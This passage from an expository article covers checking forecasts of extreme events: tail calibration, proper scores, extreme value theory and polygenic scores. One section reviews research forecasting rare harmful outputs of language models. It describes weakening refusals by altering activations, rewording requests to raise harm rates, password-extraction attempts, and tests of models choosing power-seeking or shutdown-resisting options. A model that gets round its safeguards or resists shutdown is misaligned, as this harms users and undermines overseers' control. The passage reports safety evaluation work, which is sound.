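The spread of the data gives some evidence about which assumption is right. In this example, outcomes spread over a width of 1 at $x=0.5$ and 2 at $x=1$, whereas noise added to the outcome would give the same width at both. But a measuring instrument that becomes less precise at high values could produce the same widening. Shen and Meinshausen consider their assumption reasonable for many real datasets. Even where it holds, it extends the curve only as far as the noise reaches, which is $x=1.5$ in this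 example. A prediction at $x=3$ would need a further assumption, such as a known law.

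## How can one check whether predictions of extremes are reliable?

The usual way to check probability forecasts is to compare the predicted probabilities with what happened. When each forecast is a whole distribution, as for tomorrow's rainfall, this means finding where the outcome fell within it. Let $F(y)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $y$. If $Y$ is the actual outcome, $F(Y)$ is its percentile within the forecast. For calibrated forecasts, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of their forecasts.

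A forecaster can pass this check and still be far wrong about extremes. In an example from Allen and colleagues, the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For each forecast, the forecaster tosses a coin and predicts an even spread either from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 2. The outcome always lands in the upper half of the low forecast and in the lower half of the high one, so over many cases the percentiles spread evenly and the forecaster passes. But outcomes above 0.99 occur 1% of the time, while the forecasts give them an average chance of 25.5% (0.5% in the low forecast and 50.5% in the high one).

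Average accuracy can be a misleading guide to how well a model predicts extremes. *TailWeather* (2026) describes an experiment with a trained correction to FourCastNet's forecasts. The correction reduced the ordinary error in wind speed by 30–55% at seven days, but it made the detection of extreme events worse at every lead time, even though its training had given extra weight to extremes. The experiment doesn't establish why detection got worse.

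### Judging forecasts only after disasters

Checking forecasts only on the occasions when an extreme occurred rewards forecasters who exaggerate, as the simulation by Lerch and colleagues showed. This happens even when forecasters give full distributions instead of single numbers. The simulation scored these distributions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between a forecast distribution and the outcome, so lower is better. Across all outcomes, the best forecaster scored 0.46 and the extremist 2.05. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist scored better than the best forecaster, with 0.79 against 0.96.

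A score is proper if forecasters get the best average by stating the distribution they believe. Multiplying a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome $y$ changes the best forecast from the true density $g(y)$ to one proportional to $w(y)g(y)$. Counting only outcomes above a threshold sets the weight to zero below it, so forecasters score best by always predicting an extreme with certainty.

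Courts can create the same incentive. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for not warning of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

This problem is most serious when events are hard to predict. In the simulation, the best forecaster still ranks first on the extreme cases if the predictable part accounts for most of the variation.

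A fairer method weights thresholds instead of outcomes. For every possible threshold $z$, the CRPS takes the squared gap between the forecast probability of staying at or below $z$ and what happened, and adds these up. The threshold-weighted version adds up only the part above some high level $r$:

$$\int_r^\infty \big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{Y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{Y\le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. This score includes every case, so a forecaster who predicts disaster pays for it on quiet days. With $r$ at the 95th percentile, the best forecaster scores 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. But a forecaster who issues the same overall distribution every time scores 0.019. The score exposes crude exaggeration easily, but it barely separates the best possible forecaster from one who knows nothing about the individual case.

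### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking how often outcomes exceed a high threshold $t$, and by how much. The forecast probability of exceeding $t$ is $1-F(t)$. If the outcome does exceed it, its percentile within the part of the forecast above $t$ is

$$Z_t = \frac{F(Y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}.$$

For example, if a forecast gives a 10% chance of more than 20 millimetres of rain and a 5% chance of more than 30, an outcome of exactly 30 has $Z_{20}=0.5$. In its basic form, tail calibration requires that for every $u$ between 0 and 1,

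$$\frac{P(Y>t \text{ and } Z_t\le u)}{E[1-F(t)]} \to u$$

as $t$ rises toward the highest possible outcome. Here $P$ is the share of all cases, and $E$ is the average over all cases, including those without an extreme. The condition is equivalent to two simpler ones:

$$\frac{P(Y>t)}{E[1-F(t)]}\to 1 \quad\text{(occurrence)}, \qquad P(Z_t\le u \mid Y>t)\to u \quad\text{(severity)}.$$

The severity condition uses percentiles because any two heavy tails would appear to agree if compared in millimetres. In a heavy tail, nearly every value above a very high threshold exceeds it by more than any fixed amount.

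The severity condition uses only cases where an extreme occurred, but the best forecaster passes it because outcomes above $t$ follow the part of its forecast above $t$. The occurrence condition detects forecasts that exaggerate the chance of an extreme. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist gives an average chance of 80% to outcomes that occur 5% of the time, so the ratio of observed frequency to forecast probability is about 0.06 when it should be 1.

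The "misinformed forecaster" of Allen and colleagues correctly predicts the occurrence of extremes but not their severity. Suppose each day's rainfall exceeds $y$ with probability $e^{-\Delta_1 y}$, so the expected rainfall is $1/\Delta_1$. The rate $\Delta_1$ varies from day to day, following a gamma distribution with mean 1 and, say, variance 1/4. The forecaster uses the right formula but replaces $\Delta_1$ with $\Delta_2$, an independent draw from the same gamma distribution, so the forecasts have the right distribution across days but are unrelated to the rainfall on any given day.

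Averaging over the gamma distribution gives

$$P(Y>t)=E[1-F(t)]=\left(1+\frac t4\right)^{-4},$$

so the occurrence ratio is exactly 1 at every threshold. Outcomes above 36, for instance, occur once in 10,000 days, and the average forecast probability is also 1 in 10,000. But such outcomes come mostly on days when $\Delta_1$ is small and very heavy rain is likely. On average they exceed the threshold by $(4+t)/3$, which is 13.3 at $t=36$. The forecaster doesn't know that these days are unusual and predicts an average excess of only 1.33, whatever the threshold. Fewer than a tenth of the outcomes above 36 fall in the lower half of the range forecast for them, and this share goes to zero as the threshold rises.

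Conversely, a forecaster who states twice the true probability of exceeding each level above some height gets the severity right but has an occurrence ratio of one half.

A forecast can meet both conditions without being informative. For example, a forecaster who issues the overall distribution of rainfall every day meets them without knowing anything about tomorrow's weather. Allen and colleagues therefore define stricter versions that apply the same conditions within groups of cases, such as days that were known in advance to be stormy.

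### Why a good score does not guarantee a good tail

Scores are the standard way to compare forecasts, so it would be convenient if one of them could identify the right tail. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no proper score can do this reliably. Let $G$ be the true distribution and $H$ one with a heavier tail, and let the forecast $M$ be a mixture with a small share $\lambda$ of $H$ and the rest $G$. However small $\lambda$ is, $M$ has the wrong tail. Write $S(A,B)$ for the average score of forecast $A$ when outcomes follow $B$, with lower scores better. Then

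$$S(M,G)-S(G,G)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\big[S(G,H)-S(H,H)\big].$$

The right-hand side shrinks to zero with $\lambda$, so the wrong forecast can score almost as well as the truth. The bound follows from considering outcomes drawn from $M$. Because the score is proper, forecasting $M$ then does at least as well on average as forecasting $G$. A share $1-\lambda$ of these outcomes comes from $G$ and a share $\lambda$ from $H$, so $M$'s gain over $G$ on the outcomes from $H$ must at least offset its loss on those from $G$. That gain can't exceed what forecasting $H$ itself would gain over $G$, which gives the bound.

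For example, suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and the forecast adds a one-in-a-thousand chance that the outcome comes from a Cauchy distribution instead. This raises the average CRPS by about two parts in ten million. But the forecast probability of an outcome above 6 is about 1 in 19,000, more than 50,000 times too high.

Leaving out a real but rare heavy tail is a more dangerous mistake, but the CRPS penalises it by the same tiny amount. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome, penalises it much more, but only if one of the rare outcomes appears in the test data.

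Allen and colleagues show that using many scores at once doesn't solve the problem. If a collection of scores gives at least some minimum penalty to every forecast with too heavy a tail, it must also give unlimited penalties when the true tail is heavier than the forecast's. Such a collection could separate right forecasts from wrong ones but not usefully rank imperfect ones. Scores are still useful for less extreme questions. Brehmer and Strokorb note that people often need a high percentile rather than the ultimate shape of the tail, and a score can assess a percentile forecast.

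### Applying the checks to real forecasts

A tail check can at least show what kind of error a forecast makes. To estimate the occurrence ratio, one divides the number of outcomes above a threshold by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it. A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts understate how often outcomes exceed the threshold. A histogram of $Z_t$ should be flat. If values pile up near 1, outcomes above the threshold are larger than forecast.

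Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, applied these checks to forecasts three days ahead. Record heat occurred 1.48 times as often as the physics-based IFS ensemble predicted. For the two AI ensembles, the ratios were about 0.97 and 0.95, and the severity they predicted was also close to correct. The statistical correction that brought the IFS's error on records down to the AI models' level made its predicted probabilities too high, with a ratio of 0.72. Comparing errors only on observed records would not have revealed this, because it leaves out false alarms.

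Allen and colleagues tested one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts at 112 stations in central Europe, using 81,548 pairs of forecasts and observations from 2017 and 2018. They compared the raw IFS ensemble of 51 forecasts, a smoothed version, and two statistical corrections. One correction assumed that rainfall follows a logistic distribution, and the other used the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, whose upper tail can be heavier.

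| Forecast | Ordinary calibration | Calibration above 5, 10 and 15 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | Too narrow and too wet | Poor, and worse at higher thresholds |
| Smoothed ensemble | Worse than the raw ensemble | Better, but still poor |
| Logistic correction | Good | Poor, with too light a tail |
| GEV correction | Good | Much better |

The logistic correction had an average CRPS about 1% better than the GEV correction. Someone relying on CRPS and the ordinary check would have chosen the forecasts with the worse tail.

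The evidence that the GEV forecasts were calibrated in the tail is mixed. They failed a test of severity at thresholds of 5 and 10 millimetres (p-values of 0.00 and 0.01) but passed at 15 (0.83). They passed a test of occurrence at 5 and 10 (0.59 and 0.13) but narrowly failed at 15 (0.04). These tests treat every forecast-observation pair as independent, although one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations, so they probably overstate the evidence against all the methods. But when Allen and colleagues used a separate threshold for each station, based on its own climate, both corrections had tails that were clearly too light. The GEV distribution was the better choice, but the study doesn't show that its forecasts were calibrated in the tail.

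### Training a model to be calibrated in the tail

Forecasters can also build the tail check into training. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) did this for three-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. They defined extremes as speeds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5%. They trained their models to minimise the average CRPS, adding either a direct penalty for tail miscalibration or extra weight on the CRPS above the threshold.

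They tried a simple linear model, a neural network that outputs a normal curve cut off at zero, and a generative network that can produce a distribution of any shape. The table shows changes compared with ordinary training, at one setting of the penalty, averaged over 100 training runs for each network:

| Model | Addition | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
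| Linear | Tail penalty | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.77% worse |
| Linear | Extra weight | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.09% worse |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | 2% lower | 16% higher | 0.12% worse |
| Neural network | Extra weight | 49% lower | 10% lower | 0.11% worse |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | 57% lower | 42% higher | 0.98% worse |
| Generative network | Extra weight | 49% lower | 1% lower | 0.15% worse |

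The linear model's overall miscalibration rose by 187%, but from a small starting value, and the tail improved by more in absolute terms. Even so, extra weight seems the better option in this study, because it cut tail miscalibration by almost half in all three models and worsened the average score by no more than 0.15%.

In principle, making a model better calibrated for extremes need not worsen its average score, because the true distribution is calibrated everywhere and also has the best average score. A trade-off arises when a model can't represent that distribution or has too little data to learn it. For example, a truncated normal curve that fits everyday winds may have the wrong shape for storms, and stretching it to fit storms worsens its fit to everyday winds.

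Penalising only errors in severity brings back the forecaster's trap, because a model can improve its distribution above the threshold while getting the chance of reaching it wrong. In tests, this penalty improved performance on severity but made it much worse on all the other measures.

The 100 training runs also show that ordinary checks reveal little about the tail. The runs used the same data and design and differed only in the randomness of training. The neural networks had almost the same average CRPS and overall calibration, yet some were reasonably well calibrated for extreme winds and others were badly wrong. All 100 generative networks were miscalibrated in the tail, by widely varying amounts. A network picked for having the best tail calibration on a test set would tend to look better there than it really is (the winner's curse), so its calibration would need to be tested again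 on new data.

### How many cases a check needs

If an event has probability $p$, then $n$ independent cases contain $np$ events on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. For rare events this is close to $\sqrt{np}$, so the typical relative error in the estimated probability is

$$\frac{\sqrt{np}}{np}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Estimating an event's frequency with a standard error of 20% requires 25 occurrences, which for a 1-in-1,000 event means 25,000 cases. Even then, the estimate will be within 20% of the truth only about two-thirds of the time. Raising this to 95% takes about 96 occurrences, or 96,000 cases.

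Small tests can miss serious errors. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 1-in-1,000 chance when the true chance is twice that. In 1,000 cases we would expect two events, but a correct forecast would also produce two or more 26% of the time. In 10,000 cases we would expect 20 events, and a correct forecast would produce 20 or more only about 0.3% of the time.

Seeing no events is also weaker evidence than it seems. If each case independently has probability $p$ of an event, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. A thousand cases without an event are therefore compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an event rate of up to 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an event.

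Checking predictions of severity is even harder because only the cases above the threshold can be used. With 25 such cases, the measured share that falls in the lower half of the forecast range has a typical error of 10 percentage points.

These figures assume independent cases, but extremes often come in clusters. If events always occur together in groups of ten, 250 events give only as much information about the rate as 25 independent ones. Heat records cluster because one heatwave can break them in many neighbouring places at once.

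Ordinary cases can sometimes make up for the shortage of extreme ones. Lerch and colleagues simulated tests between a normal distribution and a heavier-tailed Student-t distribution with the same variance, using samples with about five expected cases in the tail. Far out in the tail, the plain logarithmic score detected the wrong forecast much more often than scores that counted only the tail, because the two distributions also differ in the middle, where data are plentiful. Ordinary cases help only if a forecast with the wrong tail is also wrong in the middle. In the example with the rare Cauchy outcomes, the two distributions are almost identical in the middle, so even a very large number of ordinary cases would provide little evidence about which tail is right.

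## Can events rarer than any in the data be forecast?

A forecast of extreme events can't be checked until at least a few of them have occurred. An engineer may have to design a dam for a flood expected once in 10,000 years with only a century of records, and an AI company may have to judge a model's rarest failures after a test in which nothing went wrong. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models the largest values in a sample, extends the pattern among those values to rarer ones.

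### One family of curves

Choose a high threshold $u$, keep only the cases above it, and call the amount by which each case exceeds it the excess. In the 1970s, the mathematicians Guus Balkema, Laurens de Haan and James Pickands showed that for nearly all standard distributions, excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(Y-u>x \mid Y>u)\;\approx\;\left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

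The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape $\xi$ sets how quickly larger excesses become rare. If $\xi$ is positive, the tail is heavy and eventually follows a power law. If $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-x/\sigma}$, an exponential tail. If $\xi$ is negative, no excess can be larger than $\sigma/|\xi|$.

A single family is enough because we can always raise the threshold. If the excesses approach a fixed form as $u$ rises, raising $u$ further must leave that form unchanged except for its scale, and only the curves in this family have that property. When the threshold moves from $u$ to $v$, $\xi$ stays the same and the scale becomes $\sigma+\xi(v-u)$.

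The theorem doesn't specify how high the threshold must be. For a normal distribution, the shape tends to zero as the threshold rises, but so slowly that in practice the fitted shape is always negative, as Belzile and Davison (2026) note in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*. At a threshold 3 standard deviations above average, the shape is still about −0.07, which implies a ceiling between 7 and 8 standard deviations. If heights were exactly normal up to that point, a curve fitted to the heights of tall men would have a maximum below the height of Shawn Bradley, who is 8.6 standard deviations above average.

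### Two curves for the same data

Suppose a rain gauge has recorded 100 days above the threshold, and the best estimate of the shape is 0.1. The standard error of this estimate is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.11. Shapes of 0 and 0.2 are therefore both within one standard error, and with suitable scales they fit the data about equally well. They give these excesses:

| Share of excesses that are larger | Shape 0, scale 11 mm | Shape 0.2, scale 9 mm |
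|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 8 mm | 7 mm |
| 1 in 10 | 25 mm | 26 mm |
| 1 in 100 | 51 mm | 68 mm |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 mm | 239 mm |

The largest of 100 excesses is usually near the 1-in-100 level, where the curves differ by 17 mm. Luck can easily hide that difference, since the curve with shape 0 would produce an excess above 68 mm in 19% of such samples. At the 1-in-10,000 level, the second curve's estimate is 239 mm, which is 2.4 times the first's. The probabilities differ far more, since an excess above 239 mm has a chance of less than 1 in 2 billion under the first curve. Reducing the standard error of the shape to 0.01 would take about 12,000 excesses.

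A lower threshold gives more excesses, but it also lets ordinary cases influence the estimated shape of the tail. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 methods of choosing the threshold and concluded that there is usually no correct one, because most distributions change gradually from their middle to their tail. They applied many of these methods to summer rainfall in Padova, Italy, from 1878 to 2016. Estimates of the 100-year level, the daily rainfall that a summer has a 1% chance of exceeding, ranged from 48 to 348 mm. The lowest estimate is clearly wrong, because 41 days in those 139 summers had more than 48.5 mm.

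Methods that fitted the generalized Pareto curve directly agreed much better, with estimates of the 100-year level from 108 to 125 mm. But the record covers 139 years, so estimating that level doesn't require extrapolating beyond it. Two of these fits used thresholds of 14 and 38 mm and found shape parameters of 0.08 and 0.24. Their 100-year levels are 110 and 125 mm, but the same curves give 10,000-year levels of about 220 and 400 mm.

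Extrapolation has also failed in practice. Simple extreme value methods applied to Venezuelan rainfall gave no particular cause for concern before 1999, according to Coles and Pericchi (2003) in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*. In December 1999, more than 410 mm fell in a day, almost three times the previous maximum. Süveges and Davison (2012), in *A case study of a "Dragon-King"*, attribute the failure to both an inaccurate model of the tail and poor treatment of rare events that occur in clusters.

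### Forecasting rare failures of language models

A developer might test a language model on thousands of queries, while users send billions. If one query in 100 million causes a serious failure, a test of a million queries will probably miss it, but 10 billion user queries will produce about 100 failures.

The number of failures in a test is often zero, which leaves little to extrapolate from. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses each query's probability of producing the unwanted output. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal once may get a harmful answer on another try. Two queries that both got refusals may have failure probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a trillion, and the difference is informative even if neither fails in the test. The fraction of failures among many sampled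 answers estimates this probability. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used a substitute that needed less computation, the probability of one specific unwanted answer, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities without sampling.

They then converted each probability $p$ to a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

and assumed that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ falls in a straight line. This is the generalized Pareto curve with shape 0, applied to $\psi$. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. The highest score expected among $n$ queries is the one that a share $1/n$ of queries exceeds.

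On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of test queries have probabilities above $10^{-10}$ and the top 0.1% above $10^{-8}$. That factor is then 0.8, so the forecast probability is $10^{-6.4}$ for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about $10^{-5.1}$ for the riskiest of 100,000.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the study for general readers, compares forecasting such events to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also shows how such forecasts can fail, because many lakes in summer stay warm for several metres and then turn cold abruptly.

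The main experiments covered 19 requests for dangerous technical information. An AI model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each, and Jones and colleagues tested four Claude models from 2024. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results for 10,000 to 90,000 others, or up to 500,000 when they reused queries. The baseline fitted a normal curve to all the scores, so it extrapolated from typical queries rather than the riskiest ones. Average errors, in orders of magnitude, were:

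| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one unwanted output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of 10, so the rest must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of 10. The line underestimated the probability in 34% of cases and the baseline in 72%, which matters because an underestimate is worse than an overestimate in a safety test.

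In most of these forecasts, the failure was producing one fixed sentence. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku used repeated sampling and counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. Errors averaged only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were much higher and the forecasts reached only 10,000 queries. Another experiment gave a model multiple-choice questions in which one option was bad, such as seeking power or resisting being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Where no test prompt had made the bad option the more likely choice, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the method's advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer would most need it.

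### Measuring the probability for each query

A model can fail rarely because few queries cause trouble or because a troublesome query only occasionally gets a bad answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, concentrated on the second cause. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, with no special tricks to get around the models' safeguards, and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

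| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, sampled answers from the altered model, and had another AI model judge which were harmful. Each harmful answer $x$ is weighted by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is its probability under the original model and $q(x)$ its probability under the altered one. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of sampled answers estimates the probability that the original model gives a harmful answer.

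For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the altered model 1 time in 5. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 are harmful, and each counts on average as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer. The total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers directly from the original model would have a 95% chance of finding no harmful ones.

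The altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer the original can, preferably in similar proportions. If it hardly ever produces one kind of failure, a moderate sample will probably miss it. Angell and colleagues reduced this risk by mixing the two models' word probabilities or switching back to the original model partway through an answer. They matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

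Their reference values came from 10,000 direct samples per query, so they can't be used to check estimates far below 1 in 10,000, and some estimates were as low as 5 in a trillion. A later method has better evidence at low rates. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimated failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000 from about 1,000 labelled answers, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of independent direct measurements. The paper also found that reweighting could be badly wrong when failures took several forms.

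Small changes of wording matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues had an AI model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. They then split the 7,725 rewrites at random, using 30% as evaluation queries and 70% as deployment queries. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation queries with probabilities of at most $\tau$, the forecast chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

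$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

The forecasts were close to the results for the deployment queries, but this was an easy test. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. Each request had 25 rewrites, so almost certainly every request also had at least one in the evaluation set. The test therefore shows that the method can predict results for new wordings of familiar requests, but it doesn't show whether the method works for new kinds of request.

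This forecast used the observed distribution rather than extreme value theory, so it gives no chance to probabilities higher than any in the evaluation set. If one of the roughly 2,300 evaluation queries exceeds $\tau$, the forecast chance that any of the 5,400 deployment queries does is about 90%, but if none does, the forecast is zero. Forecasting beyond the data would require a fitted tail like the one Jones and colleagues used. Angell and colleagues suggest that their own estimates could improve that method by replacing its fixed target sentences.

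### What the forecasts assume

The line through the ten highest scores is reliable only if those scores lie far enough into the tail. They are the top 10% of 100 test queries, but the top 1% of 1,000. The average error for the highest probability fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000, partly because the larger test also left a shorter distance to extrapolate.

Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude. They suggest that reaching billions of queries requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, which seems optimistic. The ten highest scores among 1,000 cover a tenfold range of rarity, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A line fitted to those scores must extend through six more tenfold steps to reach 1 in a billion, and a slight bend would matter much more there than it did in the experiments.

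Deployment queries must also resemble the test queries, and a good fit to any finite sample can't rule out a rarer fault. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of a kind that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case its ten highest scores would not reveal the problem. A million deployment queries would produce about 50 of these failures.

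*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the same forecasting method on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the second set was only about eight times larger.

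They attribute such errors to three causes. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the fitted line too steep, so the forecast comes out too high. This may be why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk only 34% of the time. A bend in the tail can make the forecast too high or too low. If a rare kind of query is missing from the test, the forecast comes out too low. The method may have done better in the original study because queries that one AI model wrote from a single set of instructions are probably more alike than real users' prompts.

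A change in the mix of queries can make forecasts less accurate. In another experiment, a model had to keep a password secret while users tried to extract it. When the test contained only the mildest of four types of attempt and deployment contained the other three, the average squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

The forecasts also assume that nobody is searching for failures, because they treat $n$ deployment queries as $n$ random draws. An attacker learns from each attempt and concentrates on what nearly worked. Even repeating the same query raises the risk. A query with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer per try has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 tries. Rewording the query can raise the risk too. With 100 answers per query, 11% of a sample of the original requests produced a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 61% when Angell and colleagues used the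 riskiest of the 25 rewrites.

### Forecasting or searching

Testers can also search for rare failures by adjusting prompts until the model fails or by training it to show the behaviour. Jones and colleagues argue that such a search may find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and may miss more likely ones because it explores the wrong kind of input or gets stuck. Finding a failure also doesn't show how often it will happen. Schwarzer and Niekum add that causing many severe failures on purpose may be dangerous even during a test. This objection also applies to importance sampling.

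These arguments are strongest for accidents among ordinary users. Against determined attackers, a developer needs to know how hard it is to find a query that works. Testers can measure this more directly than a forecast does by searching for such queries themselves, provided they search as well as the attackers do. They may also find kinds of failure that were missing from the test queries and so could not be forecast from them.

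Forecasts can help direct a search. Jones and colleagues used them to predict whether a fixed budget would find riskier queries if spent on many from a cheap model or on fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

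If a model's scores on common queries carry little information about rare ones, no method of extrapolation will work. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained models to make their failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set and penalised the forecast's error. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error about 60-fold for passwords not used in training and greatly reduced the highest probability of revealing one. But they tested the trained models only on kinds of prompt seen in training, so the improvement may not extend to a kind of attack nobody has thought of.

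## Do polygenic scores work for people with extreme traits?

Geneticists build polygenic scores mostly from common variants, but an extreme trait may come from a rare one. Large health databases include enough people with extreme traits to check this, since the top 1% of 130,000 people is 1,300 people. For most traits tested so far, people at one or both extremes have scores closer to average than the pattern in the rest of the population predicts.

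### How a polygenic score is built

At each variant, a person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of a particular version of the DNA. A genome-wide association study compares many people and estimates, one variant at a time, how much a trait changes on average with each extra copy. The score adds these effects up:

$$S=\sum_j \beta_j x_j - c.$$

Here $x_j$ is the number of copies of variant $j$ that a person carries, $\beta_j$ is the estimated effect of one copy, and $c$ is a constant that makes the average score zero.

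A variant is common if its less frequent version makes up more than 1% of the copies in a population, and rare otherwise. A version with frequency $p$ that adds $\beta$ standard deviations per copy explains about $2p(1-p)\beta^2$ of the variance in the trait. A version with a frequency of 30% that adds 0.05 standard deviations per copy explains about 0.1% of the variance. So does one with a frequency of 0.05% that adds 1 standard deviation per copy, although only about 1 person in 1,000 carries it. Variants that explain less variance take larger studies to detect, and many rare variants explain far less than 0.1%, so most scores leave them out.

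### Why the line should be straight

If a trait is the sum of thousands of small genetic effects and a normally distributed remainder, the polygenic score and the trait are close to jointly normal. Galton's regression formula then gives a straight line for the average score at each trait value, even in the tails.

One rare variant with a large effect can bend the ends of this line. Suppose that 1 person in 500 carries a variant that raises a trait by 3 units. The rest of the trait is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the score has a correlation of 0.3 with that part. A line fitted to the whole population then overestimates the average score in the upper tail:

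| Part of the population | Share carrying the variant | Shortfall in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2% | 0.01 |
| Top 1% | 15% | 0.12 |
| Top 0.1% | 68% | 0.59 |

The variant explains less than 2% of the variance in the trait, yet most people in the top 0.1% carry it. Very few people reach that level through small effects alone, so even a cause found in 1 in 500 people can account for most of the people there. The rare Cauchy errors in the earlier example dominated the highest scores in the same way. The common variants correspond to the true value in that example, and the rare variant corresponds to the error.

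### Seventy-four traits in the UK Biobank

In a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, Souaiaia and colleagues looked for this bend in 74 traits, including blood measurements, body measurements and cognitive tests. They had data on up to 369,132 people of European ancestry. For each trait, they estimated the variants' effects in one half of the sample and calculated scores for the other half. They then fitted a line that predicts the score from the trait value, and measured how far from it the average scores fell for the 1% of people with the lowest trait values and the 1% with the highest.

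The averages differed significantly from the line in 108 of the 148 tails, and 68 of the 74 traits had at least one such tail. In 98 of the 108, scores were closer to average than the line predicted. Phosphate followed the line in both tails. Red blood cell distribution width, a measure of how much the cells vary in size, had a shortfall of 0.50 standard deviations of the score in its upper tail. Haemoglobin had a shortfall of 0.37 in its lower tail, and sitting height had large shortfalls in both tails. These four traits are not typical, because Souaiaia and colleagues chose them as clear illustrations.

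The shortfalls were larger further into the tail, as in the example above. Averaged over traits, they were about 0.01 for the most extreme 10% of people, 0.18 for the most extreme 0.5% and 0.33 for the most extreme 0.1%. Fewer individual results were significant at 0.1%, where a typical tail contained only about 130 people.

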